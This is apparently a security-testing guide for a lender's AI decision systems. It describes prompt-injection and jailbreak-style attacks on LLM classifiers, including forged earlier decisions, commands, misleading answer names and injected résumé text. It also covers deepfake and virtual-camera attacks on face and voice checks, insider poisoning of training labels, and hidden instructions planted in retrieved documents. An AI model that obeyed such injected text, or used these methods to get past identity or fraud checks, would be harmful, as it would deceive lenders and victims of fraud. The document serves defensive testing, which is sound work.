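A successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, and the search against all seven models cost $32.27. Ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Clef and gpt-6-luna were almost equally accurate, but attacks on gpt-6-luna succeeded 19 percentage points more often.

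Accuracy under attack is a strict measure because it counts a record as lost if the attacker can produce any wrong answer. A borrower who wants a pause has no reason to force a refusal, so the most useful figure for D is targeted success for "grant" alone.

Full control is much less common when the list of answers is long. On Jev 1.14, the attacker could force every wrong answer on 21 of the 44 records with exactly two wrong answers, but on only 2 of the 105 with five or more. D always has two wrong answers, so the 20.2% average could make a model like Jev 1.14 look safer for D's job than it is.

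Attack success also depended on the task. When the two Jev versions routed complaints, attacks succeeded only 3% to 9% of the time, because the complaint itself contradicted the false claim. When the models had to pick which file a bug fix had changed, several answers were plausible, and attacks on every model succeeded at least 83% of the time. These figures are rough because each task had only 15 records.

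A plain command worked on gpt-6-luna 1.2% of the time, but adding a false record of an earlier decision raised that to 68.2%. About half of the successful searches against gpt-6-luna and the two Jev versions used no command, so a tester who tried only commands would have called these models nearly immune.

Birur and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the models follow such claims because real records often contain earlier decisions. D has the same problem, since a borrower may truthfully write that someone in collections agreed by phone to a pause.

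### One model behind two interfaces

OpenAI offers gpt-6-luna through a fixed-answer interface and an ordinary chat interface. The fixed-answer interface is more restrictive, but it was easier to attack. Targeted success was 88.2% through the fixed-answer interface and 76.5% through chat, and full control was 77.2% and 45.2%, respectively. When the chat version reasoned before answering, targeted success fell as low as 59.9%.

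The experiment can't show why, because several things changed at once. The fixed-answer interface reports probabilities to two decimal places. The chat interface reports none, so the researchers asked each question nine times and counted the answers, which gave their search a much coarser signal. The chat version also didn't receive the short names of the answers, although the attack text used them. The two interfaces may also give the model different hidden instructions, and the only evidence that they run the same model is that both report the same model name.

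Some of the 12-point gap may therefore come from the attacker having less information rather than from the model being more robust. A tester could check part of this by rounding the fixed-answer probabilities to the nearest ninth and running the search again. Attack texts found through the fixed-answer interface worked on only 28.0% of attempts through chat, so a buyer should test the interface it will use.

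### Why other studies report different rates

JevBreak was written by employees of Enkrypt AI, a security vendor that benefits if buyers worry about these models. But university researchers have also attacked Jev, and they have reported rates both far below and well above JevBreak's.

*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev on 510 rebuilt cases in which a software agent reads a tool's output and chooses its next action from three options. Text hidden in the output asked for an action the user had not requested. Jev chose that action in 1.8% of cases, and in 3.5% after 24 more queries with variants from a fixed set of 72. One attack succeeded among the 468 cases where the correct action was clear and the attacker controlled only a small part of the text.

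*JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much more freedom. Its program could insert natural-sounding background sentences anywhere in the text to steer the model toward the wrong answer that already had the highest probability. Within 64 queries, it changed 61.4% of Jev's correct decisions and between 64.9% and 73.2% of those made by three other systems.

Two studies fall in between. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried twelve kinds of edit, including changes to the answer list. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) allowed only comments that added no facts. The table compares all six studies on the same version, Jev 1.13.

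| Study | What the attacker could change | Queries per attack | Cases | Correct decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | Text in one field, from fixed variants | 24 after the first | An agent's next action | 3.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Forged earlier verdicts, in fixed wording | 1 | Phishing emails | Up to 29% |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to ten labelled comments with no new facts | Up to 100 | Questions on short texts, stories and reviews | 34.7% |
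| Birur and colleagues | Any text after one field | Up to 256 | 16 business tasks, every wrong answer | 36.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Twelve kinds of edit | Up to 1,024 | 862 questions, mostly typical of web services | 46.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Natural-sounding sentences anywhere | Up to 64 | Knowledge, reasoning and tool choice | 61.4% |

Changing only the task can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. Li and colleagues sent Jev forged verdicts claiming that an earlier check had cleared the content. The forgeries got no harmful requests past Jev when it was moderating a chatbot's input for specific hazards. In phishing detection, which required judging each email as a whole, the strongest forgeries got Jev to pass 19% to 29% of the emails it had flagged. Those rates are based on only 62 emails.

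The share of decisions that change also depends on the search budget. In a sample from Hu and colleagues, one attempt changed 13.1% of decisions and a full search changed 43.2%.

JevBreak reports a lower attack success rate for Jev than JevOut does, even though it allowed cruder text and more queries. Much of the difference may come from how successes are counted, because JevBreak averages over every wrong answer, including implausible ones. Its figures for accuracy before and under attack imply that the attacker could force at least one wrong answer on about 64% of the records Jev 1.13 got right before the attack, which is close to JevOut's 61.4%. The tasks differ, so the match may be partly luck.

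Researchers also disagree about which changed answers are wrong. JevOut permits new facts if they don't change the correct answer, whereas Wang and colleagues reject all new facts. Three people judged each of 250 successful JevOut texts, and for 91.6% of the texts, a majority found that the text sounded natural and left the correct answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues ran JevOut's code on other questions and found that 99 of its 125 successes added facts about the case. Only 24 passed their check, which cut the success rate from 56.6% to 10.9%.

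Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, used a different rule, counting a changed answer as a failure only if two other language models still gave the original answer after the edit. Under this rule, Jev's measured failure rate fell from 69.7% to 36.6%. In the same study, resistance to one attack poorly predicted resistance to another. Of 30 models, a GLiNER2.5 model had the lowest failure rate on edited text (11.4%), but it followed inserted instructions 55.3% of the time.

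### Confidence gates under attack

A confidence gate should help if wrong answers come with lower probabilities. In JevBreak's appendix, a gate at 0.85 worked fairly well on four of the seven models, both Jev versions among them. Threshold exposure on these was between 0.3% and 4.9%. It was about one in five on decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and almost nine in ten on GLiNER2.5. (The appendix says the gate fails on two models, but its own figures describe three.)

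Even the low figures probably understate the risk, because the search stopped once it produced the intended answer and never tried to raise that answer's probability. Xu and colleagues kept searching and raised the wrong answer's probability to 0.7 or more on 45.1% of the decisions Jev had originally made correctly. This rate is much higher, although 0.7 is a lower threshold than 0.85.

A gate also gives the attacker something else to aim at. In JevBreak, failed attacks still pushed 66% to 91% of the attacked confident decisions below 0.85, so a person would have had to review them. Hu and colleagues call this review load and measured it alongside wrong answers, using a gate at 0.8. Under attack, 41.3% of the cases that Jev had decided confidently and correctly went to a person. Of the 58.7% that still passed, 23.5% were wrong, so the share of attacked requests that ended in a wrong automatic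 action was

0.587 × 0.235 = 0.138, or 13.8%

Raising the gate to 0.99 reduced the error rate among accepted answers to 7.9%, but only 37.7% of the attacked requests still got an automatic answer.

In weaker models, confidence may not separate good answers from bad ones at all. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, tested models that approve or block a software agent's actions. Confidence was as high in decisions that an attack had reversed as in the original decisions. One model's confidence had little room to fall, because its correct blocks had a median probability of only 0.57.

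A tester should also check which number the gate reads. Li and colleagues explain that when Jev chooses among n options, its separate "confidence" value is

(n × highest probability − 1) / (n − 1)

With three answers, a highest probability of 0.90 gives a confidence of 0.85. If D works this way, a gate set at 0.90 on the confidence value would require a probability of about 0.93. Neither the probability nor the confidence value guarantees how often the answers are right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of these models, calculates how many labelled cases a gate needs before its owner can promise any level of accuracy.

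The audit uses a standard result for a run of cases without a mistake. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, n correct answers in a row give 95% confidence that the true error rate is below e when

(1 − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ≤ 0.05

For an error rate below 1%, n is 298. D's earlier accuracy check used 500 old requests, which could be enough if at least 298 passed the gate and D answered all of those correctly. The promise would cover only requests like those in the sample, which nobody had written to fool D.

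### Screening job applications

Language models that screen job applicants present the same difficulty as D, because the applicant writes most of the evidence. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) distinguishes attacks on résumé screening from jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to make a model produce forbidden content. An applicant who attacks a screening model only wants to change its assessment, and the output looks normal.

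Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two language models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added either a sentence of praise or a command to one résumé, but no new qualifications. When all ten applicants had equal experience, praise moved the résumé up by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. A command moved it up by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini.

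The researchers then mixed five applicants with ten years' experience and five applicants with five years' experience. With DeepSeek-V3.2, adding a command to a less experienced applicant's résumé moved that applicant up 6.5 places on average. If the five stronger applicants normally come first, that is enough to move a weaker one almost to the top. The advantage disappeared when many applicants added text to their résumés. In the pool of equals, it was close to zero with DeepSeek-V3.2 once about 80% of the résumés contained added text. A test that adds the same text to every résumé could therefore show almost no effect and miss the advantage an applicant gains by being the only one to add it.

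The study used one job description, short additions and models that are no longer current. It also measured applicants' places in a ranking, not whether they would get an interview. If an employer interviews only the top three, a move from fourth to third matters more than a move from ninth to fifth. An employer's tester should count how many applicants gain an interview through such additions, and how many better-qualified people they displace.

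Real applicants seldom use commands. The count of hidden text in about 200,000 résumés, mentioned earlier, comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). One of the researchers works for hireEZ, the recruitment software company that supplied the résumés.

General-purpose detectors, which mostly look for commands, therefore performed badly. The researchers tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found 5 of the 100 and another found 7. The third found 87, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged contained hidden text, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 in total.

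The researchers' own detectors look for text that a program can extract from the file but a person can't see on the page. The cheaper one first checks features such as font size and colour, then sends anything suspicious to a language model for a further check. It costs about $0.0001 per résumé, and the researchers estimate that 86.1% of the résumés it flags contain hidden text. It can't detect false or flattering claims in visible text.

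### Testing the lender's payment-relief model

The lender's tester collects 300 old requests that two staff members, reading separately, would refuse. The tester sends each one unchanged to a copy of D three times. On 240 of them, D gives the right answer all three times, each time with a probability of at least 0.90. The tester attacks only these. The tester repeats each request because such models don't always give the same answer twice. Li and colleagues found that Jev changed 1.0% of its moderation decisions when they sent the same input again, and that general-purpose language models changed 4.0% to 8.6%.

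The tester's only goal is to get an automatic pause. The tester may change the letter but not the payment record, which the lender supplies. In the main run, the tester may not add facts about the borrower. In a separate run, the tester may lie, for example by inventing a job loss. If D grants a pause because of a lie, it may have applied the lender's policy correctly to false evidence, so the lender should ask for proof before looking for a better model.

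An ordinary borrower sees only the answer, so the main run allows ten attempts without probabilities. A second run provides the probabilities and allows 256 queries, because an attacker may be able to rent the same model and practise on it. Li and colleagues give Jev's price as $0.042 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), so this practice is cheap. A failed search proves little, since another search might succeed.

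Testers should try commands, false reports of earlier decisions, other people's opinions, and arguments based on a misreading of the facts. Hu and colleagues found that, after a search, direct commands changed 92.0% of Jev's correct decisions and flawed arguments changed 77.2%, so filtering out commands would leave much of the problem.

The tester also needs irrelevant text of the same length for comparison. Azizi and colleagues raised one model's rate of wrong approvals from 0% to 63% with six lines of routine server records unrelated to the decision. If irrelevant text changes D's decisions as much as argument does, honest borrowers who write long letters are probably getting wrong answers too.

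Each attack in the main run stops when D grants a pause, when the request goes to a person, or after ten attempts. Suppose these are the results:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| D grants a pause automatically | 12 | 5% |
| The request goes to a person | 84 | 35% |
| Neither happens in ten attempts | 144 | 60% |

The attack success rate against D alone is 5%. With the lender's permission, and with relief payouts switched off, the tester then mixes the 84 referred letters into the staff's ordinary work. If the staff grant ten of them, the attack has succeeded against the whole process 22 times, a rate of 9%.

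To estimate the extra work, suppose D automatically responds to 1,600 requests a month by refusing or asking for documents, and a quarter of those borrowers, 400, attack it with a text they copied online. At the same rates, D would wrongly grant 20 pauses, costing the lender €2,000 at €100 each, and staff would get 140 more letters, which would take 14 hours at six minutes each. A borrower who can write again the same day may cause several reviews, so the tester should count letters as well as borrowers.

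The tester also sends D legitimate requests that warrant a closer look, to count how many it wrongly blocks. One small language model that Azizi and colleagues tested allowed only 0.7% of attacks on another program's instructions, but it blocked every harmless message.

The answer list needs its own test because the lender's staff can edit it. Azizi and colleagues raised wrong approvals to between 93% and 100% on four models that read the names of the answers. They did this by giving the permissive answer a misleading name, without changing its definition or the case. The tester should rename D's answers in the copy and see whether its decisions change. If D also looked up the lender's relief policy, anyone who could edit that document might change D's decisions too.

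Finally, the tester can borrow a step from the Provenance Gate, a defence that Wang and colleagues propose. The gate runs the model again without any text from outsiders and accepts only the answer the model gives then. It blocked every attack they replayed, but D can't use it as a routine safeguard because it would remove the borrower's letter, which is the request. The tester can take 200 ordinary pauses that D granted and run those cases again with only the payment record. If D no longer grants 150 of them, three-quarters of the sampled pauses depend on what borrowers wrote about themselves, and the lender can start by finding out how many of those claims anyone checked.

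## Testing face, voice and document checks

Besides C, an impostor has to get past model B, the lender's selfie check, which uses pictures taken on a phone that the lender doesn't control.

### The steps of a remote check

In a full remote identity check, an app or web page first captures the applicant's face and document. A document check looks for signs of forgery, for instance by comparing the printed details with the machine-readable lines on the card. A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. A matching model then compares that person's face with the photograph on the document.

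An attacker can choose which of these steps to get past. Someone with the victim's genuine document has to imitate the victim's face well enough to pass both the liveness check and the match. Someone who forges a document with the victim's name and their own photograph can show their own face, so only the document check can stop them. The lender's tester should find out whether B or any other system checks that the document is genuine. If none does, forging a document is the easiest attack, and the tester doesn't need to make a fake face to find it.

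An attacker can fake a face or a voice in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker puts a fake in front of the camera or microphone, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a recording played through a loudspeaker. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds false pictures, video or sound into the data stream behind it. The same deepfake video can be used in either attack, by playing it on a tablet held up to the camera or by feeding it in through a program that imitates a camera. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of CLR Labs explains that good liveness checks easily recognise a screen, which pushes attackers towards injection.

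Voice checks face the same two kinds of attack, so a tester should play fake speech through a loudspeaker and also feed it directly into the call. A check that recognises the sound of a loudspeaker may miss the direct feed. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), an early draft of an international standard, lists text-to-speech software, software that converts one voice into another, and human mimicry as ways to imitate a voice. It classes a person's voice, like a picture of their face, as easy to obtain. Asking the caller to repeat random words defeats an old recording, but not software that can synthesise any sentence immediately.

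### Measuring fakes shown to the camera

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the standard method for testing presentation attacks. The current edition, ISO/IEC (2023), covers only attacks at the capture device, not the security of the whole system.

Testers group fakes by how someone makes them. Photographs from the same printer on the same paper form one attack type, whoever's face they show. For each attack type k, the tester calculates the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):

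APCER for type k = attacks of type k accepted as genuine / all attacks of type k

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures the harm to honest people:

BPCER = genuine attempts classed as attacks / all genuine attempts

A vendor can usually improve either rate by making the other worse, as VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* points out, so a buyer needs both.

These rates describe the liveness check alone. To get through the whole system, a fake must also match the victim's face. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes that do both. If 20% of masks pass the liveness check and half of those also match, the IAPAR is 10%. A newer measure, RIAPAR, adds the IAPAR to the rate at which the system rejects genuine users. ID R&D, a vendor, expects RIAPAR to make it harder to certify a product as secure while hiding its false rejections. But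 a system that accepts 1% of fakes and rejects 12% of genuine users has the same RIAPAR, 13%, as one that accepts 12% of fakes and rejects 1% of genuine users, so the tester should still report both rates.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set requirements for identity services, call for an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7% in remote checks, measured under ISO/IEC 30107-3. They don't specify whether the limit applies to each attack type or to the average. Applying it to each type fits the testing method better. *ISO 30107*, a guide to the standard, explains that testers must report the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) for each type and that the worst type determines the level of security.

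When no fake is involved, NIST allows a system to match the wrong person's face at most once in 10,000 comparisons. Its limit for accepting fakes is 700 times as high.

### Three attack types against model B

The lender's tester makes 150 attempts with each of three attack types on a test copy of B and counts an attempt as a success only if B accepts the identity.

| Attack type | Attempts | Accepted | Rate |
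|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a tablet | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Paper mask | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| **All types** | 450 | 17 | 3.8% |

The average is well below NIST's 7%, but the paper mask is above it. An average would be the right figure only if attackers picked a type at random. It also depends on which types the tester chose to include. Adding two types that never succeeded would lower it to 17 of 750, or 2.3%, without any improvement in B.

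The 10% is uncertain too. With 150 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 16%, and the true rate for the printed photograph could be as high as about 2%, even though its measured rate was zero. The tester should spread the attempts over many faces, masks and phones, because 150 attempts with one mask mostly show how well that particular mask works.

B also gives each applicant three tries. If the tries were independent, the chance of passing at least once with a paper mask would be

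1 − (1 − 0.10)³ = 27%

The same calculation with the 3.8% average gives 11%. A mask that fails once will often fail again, so the mask's real chance of passing within three tries is probably between 10% and 27%. The tester can measure it by running complete sessions of three tries.

The difference could decide whether fraud pays. In the evasion test, free changes got 20% of the flagged applications past C. With loans of €8,000 and a cost of €200 per identity, an attacker with such an application breaks even when the chance of passing B is

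€200 / (0.20 × €8,000) = 12.5%

Judged by the average, B keeps the attacker below that figure even with three tries, but an attacker who uses the paper mask may well exceed it.

### What government tests have found

The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports the liveness results published in March 2026. The results cover six active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive systems, which judge the image alone. Three of the six active systems met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks, compared with only one of the 12 passive systems.

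That passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia Public Security accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average. Another active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, which is over the department's 5% limit. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the limit for genuine users, so most of them were better at accepting genuine users than at detecting attacks.

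Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system stopped every attack in class C, which takes the most specialised equipment. Yet the system stopped too few attacks overall to meet the minimum, so it must have accepted too many of the simpler fakes.

The gap between products was even wider in an earlier round of the department's tests. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, four systems stopped every attack, while one had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts, against a median of 2%. Error rates also varied significantly between smartphones. B's tester should include cheap and old phones, since an attacker can choose whichever phone works best.

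If an attack type beats every product, a buyer can't avoid it by choosing another vendor. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on stored images. Several developers' algorithms detected printed photographs, screen replays and flexible silicone masks well, but some other attack types produced high error rates with every algorithm. The algorithms are now at least three years old, so the study is better evidence for testing each attack type separately than for how well current products perform.

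Face matching works better than liveness detection. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum standards in the department's matching test.

Document checks did worst in the department's tests, which used more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 US states and Washington DC, and thousands of fakes. Microblink, which sells document checks, says only one system stayed within the limits for both fakes and genuine documents. NIST's own limits are generous: they allow a service to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

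Independent testing of document checks is hard to arrange because real identity documents are private, as *First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2024) also describes. The lender should ask which countries' documents its vendor has tested the check on, because a good result on American driving licences is weak evidence that it will work on Portuguese identity cards.

### Feeding false data in behind the camera

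In China, a criminal group fooled the face check of a government-run platform with high-definition photographs and personal data bought on a black market. The group then issued fake tax invoices valued at US$76.2 million, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* adds that the group animated the photographs to make the people in them nod, shake their heads, blink and open their mouths. The scheme ran for less than two years before the authorities prosecuted two people.

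A copy of the MITRE ATLAS record, *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, describes how attackers used a virtual camera app to send finished video directly to the face recognition service, so they didn't need to hold a fake up to a camera. MITRE (2023) puts the losses at over $77 million, but that is the face value of fake invoices, which is not necessarily what the group earned or what the state lost. A perfect score under ISO/IEC 30107-3 would not have shown that the service could resist this attack, because the standard excludes it.

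A check can ask for movements in a random order so that attackers can't prepare the right video in advance. The ISO/IEC draft suggests having more than a hundred possible orders and choosing among them on the server, where attackers can't tamper with the choice. That requires at least five movements, which can be arranged in 120 orders, because four allow only 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Live face-swapping software can follow any order, so the check also needs to look for the visual flaws that live fakes tend to have.

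CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) is the European specification for testing such defences, and the ISO/IEC draft builds on it. At the draft's "Substantial" level, a laboratory has 25 working days to try at least ten types of fake and two methods of injection. At "High", it tries at least 15 types and three methods over at least 30 days. Some of these must not appear in the document listing the threats the product should resist.

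The laboratory also makes at least 300 genuine attempts and calculates BPCER with the same formula as before. The draft recommends a maximum of 15%, which is much looser than the 5% limit in the US government's test.

For attacks, the draft uses no percentage. An attack counts once it has worked and the laboratory has repeated it at least once. The laboratory then rates the attack's difficulty, and the product fails if

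difficulty of any repeatable attack ≤ level of the test

This rule suits injection attacks better than an average would, because an attacker who finds one working method can automate it. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's product blocked every injection in 40 days of independent testing, including at CEN's High level, and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. iProov chose to publish that result, whereas a vendor that failed could keep its report private.

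### What applies at the end of 2026

The laboratory iBeta began offering injection tests against the CEN specification in June 2026. The ISO/IEC standard is planned for publication in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

| Document | What it covers | Status | Limit on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Fakes shown to a sensor | Second edition, published in 2023 | None; it sets the testing method |
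| CEN/TS 18099 | Injected data | Approved in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years | Depends on the level tested |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | Injected data | Draft | In the 2025 draft, no repeatable attack at or below the level tested |
| NIST SP 800-63A-4 | Remote and in-person identity checks | Final since July 2025 | Under 7% for shown fakes, 10% for false documents, no figure for injection |

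SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition of the CEN specification, is dated later than the original, and iBeta's tests refer to a 2025 edition, so a buyer should ask which edition the laboratory used.

NIST requires services to check for virtual cameras, emulated devices and jailbroken or rooted phones. Services must also examine all submitted media for signs of forgery, test their detection algorithms on available fakes, and give their miss rates to client organisations on request. NIST sets no maximum miss rate, so a service that missed 40% of deepfakes could arguably comply by disclosing the figure. Vendors' miss rates are also hard to compare because each vendor may have tested on different fakes. ISO/IEC has registered a project on testing deepfake detection, but it is at an early stage.

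The AI Act doesn't require the lender to meet any of these standards, because B is not on the high-risk list. The lender can still write them into its contract with the vendor.

### What a certificate says about new attacks

Certificates can be misleading even about known attacks. As VU Security explains, ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no levels, so a vendor that advertises "Level 2" under that standard is citing a level from iBeta's own testing programme. The outside laboratory tested B 14 months ago, and B's vendor changes the model about every four months, so it has probably changed three times since.

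A certificate is weak evidence that a system will resist new types of attack. All the attack types that Ngan and colleagues used were already public, so developers could have prepared for them, yet some still defeated every algorithm. There is little reason to expect better results against types that nobody has described yet.

Attackers' tools also change faster than standards do. The April 2025 ISO/IEC draft states that software virtual cameras can't be used on a smartphone. By December, MITRE ATLAS had published a case in which iProov's testers used face-swap tools and virtual camera software to pass a mobile identity check in a test environment, according to SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025).

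A known attack can also become easier. Under the ISO/IEC draft, an attack scores points for how hard it is to devise and how hard it is to repeat. A total of 10 to 19 is Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Substantial, and 40 or more High. In the table, specialists spend two months building a hardware camera that injects video, and later someone sells software that does the same job.

| Points for | Specialists: devise | Specialists: repeat | Software: devise | Software: repeat |
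|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Expertise | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Inside knowledge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | 23 | 18 | 4 | 7 |

The draft's other two criteria, obtaining the victim's face and avoiding a human observer, add no points here. The specialists' attack scores 41, so a product tested at the Substantial level passes even if the attack works, and the laboratory records the attack as a residual risk. With the software, the score falls to 11 and the same unchanged product would fail, though its certificate may still be valid.

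The lender's tester can check how well B detects attacks the laboratory didn't use. The tester asks the vendor for a list of the types the laboratory used, then prepares two or three unlisted types without telling the vendor about them. If B accepts 1% of the listed fakes and 12% of the unlisted ones, the certificate mainly reflects B's performance on attacks the vendor had prepared for.

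## Tracing who can change the training data, the stored model and its settings

Altered applications and fake faces leave the model unchanged, but a dishonest fraud investigator at the lender could mark a friend's fraudulent applications as honest until model C learns to pass similar ones, replace C's file, or raise the score at which C refuses. To find out who could do any of this, the tester traces a decision back to everything that shaped it.

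### Drawing the path

The tester picks one recent decision and works backwards. At each step, the tester asks which file, table or person supplied the value and which accounts can write there. For C, the main path is:

application and bureau data → outcome label → training table → training job → model file → registry → running model → thresholds and rules → refusal, review or pass

The registry stores every version of a model and records which one is live. The tester should use each system's access settings to list who can write to it, because job descriptions leave out the accounts that programs use. For example, the program that copies findings into the training table every night may run under an account whose password six developers know.

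| Source of training data | Who can write to it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' reports | Anyone with an account, or a thief with someone else's | Whether one report is enough to change a label |
| Investigators' findings | Each investigator | Whether they can label cases that belong to a colleague |
| Shared or scraped data | Strangers, and whoever runs the site | Whether the data has changed since someone last inspected it |
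| Vendor updates | The vendor's staff and suppliers | Who approves an update before it goes live |
| The model's own decisions | Anyone who gets a case past the model | Which label a passed case receives |

NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use to train models.

The tester then tries the path on the copy of C. Logged in as a loan officer, the tester changes the label on one closed case that contains an invented employer's name, then looks for that name in the training table the next morning. If the name is there and nobody has received an alert, a loan officer can change what C learns. The damage from a given number of such changes has to be measured separately.

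### How undetected fraud becomes training data

C learns from investigators' findings and from missed first payments, so its own mistakes can end up in its training data:

1. An impostor's application scores 45. C passes it, and no investigator sees it.
2. The lender pays out €8,000. The impostor makes the first payment, about €270, and disappears.
3. Six weeks after the loan, the lender's system finds a first payment and no fraud finding, so it labels the application honest.
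4. The next monthly training job uses the application as an example of an honest customer.
5. The new version of C gives similar applications a slightly lower score, so they are even less likely to reach an investigator.

The impostor's payment, about 3% of the loan, may have been meant only to delay the search for them, but it also produced a false label.

False blocks can also feed back into C's training data. If C refuses an honest applicant, there is no loan and so no payment record to show that C was wrong. If the lender labels every refusal as fraud, C is then trained on its mistake as if it were correct.

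Some systems that detect attacks on equipment in factories and power plants retrain on readings from normal operation, because the equipment changes with age. NIST describes how an attacker can exploit this by imitating faulty sensor readings while the system collects that data. The detector then treats the same readings as normal during the real attack.

To find such loops, the tester needs to know, for each training example, when the model decided the case, when the label arrived, who or what set it, every later change, and which model versions were trained on the example. Many systems overwrite the old label when a new one arrives, which destroys the evidence.

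Suppose C passed 40 fraudulent applications in January. Ten of the borrowers missed the first payment, so the lender knew about them by mid-March. Investigators confirmed another 20 by the end of July, and nobody ever discovered the last ten. The share of these frauds with the label "honest" was therefore

mid-March: 30/40 = 75%

end of July: 10/40 = 25%

The tester can find the 20 late discoveries by comparing the labels C trained on in March with today's labels. Waiting until July to train C would give more accurate labels, but C would then learn from January's frauds six months late.

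To find the other ten, investigators can instead fully check a random sample of the applications that C passed. If they find three frauds in 300, about 1% of the examples labelled "honest" are fraudulent, although with so few cases the true share could be from 0.2% to 3%.

The lender can use the same history to find a dishonest investigator. If about 2% of all cases marked honest later turn out to be fraud, but 15% of one investigator's do, the lender should read that investigator's cases. An investigator who has done nothing wrong could have the same rate if they always get the hardest cases.

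### Material the model looks up

Some models look up reference material each time they make a decision, as D might with the lender's relief policy. An attacker who can edit that material can influence the model's decisions without waiting for it to be retrained. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation when a language model writes or chooses the answer.

In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector of this kind. They built a library of 2,000 short descriptions of past network traffic, 200 for each of ten classes (one harmless and nine kinds of attack). For each new piece of traffic, a program retrieved the five best-matching descriptions, and a small language model used them to choose a class. They ran 499 test cases, about 50 per class, and repeated the experiment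 three times with different random choices.

The researchers poisoned the library by relabelling descriptions of attacks as harmless and putting them back in. These descriptions still resembled attack traffic, so the program was likely to retrieve them when a real attack arrived. The researchers also built a defence that moves suspicious descriptions down the list, mainly those that resemble one class but carry another's label. The table gives the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, averaged across the ten classes.

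| Poisoned descriptions, as a share of the library | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The paper reports a "recovery" of 57% at the highest dose, calculated by dividing the defended score by the score on a clean library. The same calculation gives 62% for the undefended detector. The defence did not help at doses of 5% or more, and it did slight harm at the higher doses, probably because it also pushed down useful descriptions. The paper names the label check as the main source of robustness, but when each part of the defence was tested separately, the label check alone lowered the score at the 30% dose from 0.170 to 0.153.

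One or two poisoned descriptions changed nothing, but the researchers tried this in only one run and didn't target a particular case. An attacker who wants one intrusion to pass could write descriptions that match it. The average score falls even when the detector only mislabels one kind of attack as another, which doesn't help an intruder, so a tester should count the attacks that the detector classifies as harmless only after the poisoning.

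The detector was also weak before anyone attacked it. XGBoost, the tree-model program, scored 0.678 on the same cases. In a smaller check with 200 cases, the five retrieved descriptions included one from the right class only 19% of the time, so the poison had few correct descriptions to displace. The same attack might do more damage to a better detector.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction to one retrieved description. When the program also retrieved four clean descriptions, the five instructions they tried changed between 0.6% and 2.4% of the labels. When it retrieved only the altered description, the instructions changed 35% to 55%. The defence had no effect in that case because it works by reordering descriptions, and there was only one. With five descriptions, the defence made three of the five instructions more damaging. One of these, written to claim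 an administrator's authority, reduced the score to 0.240 without the defence and 0.161 with it.

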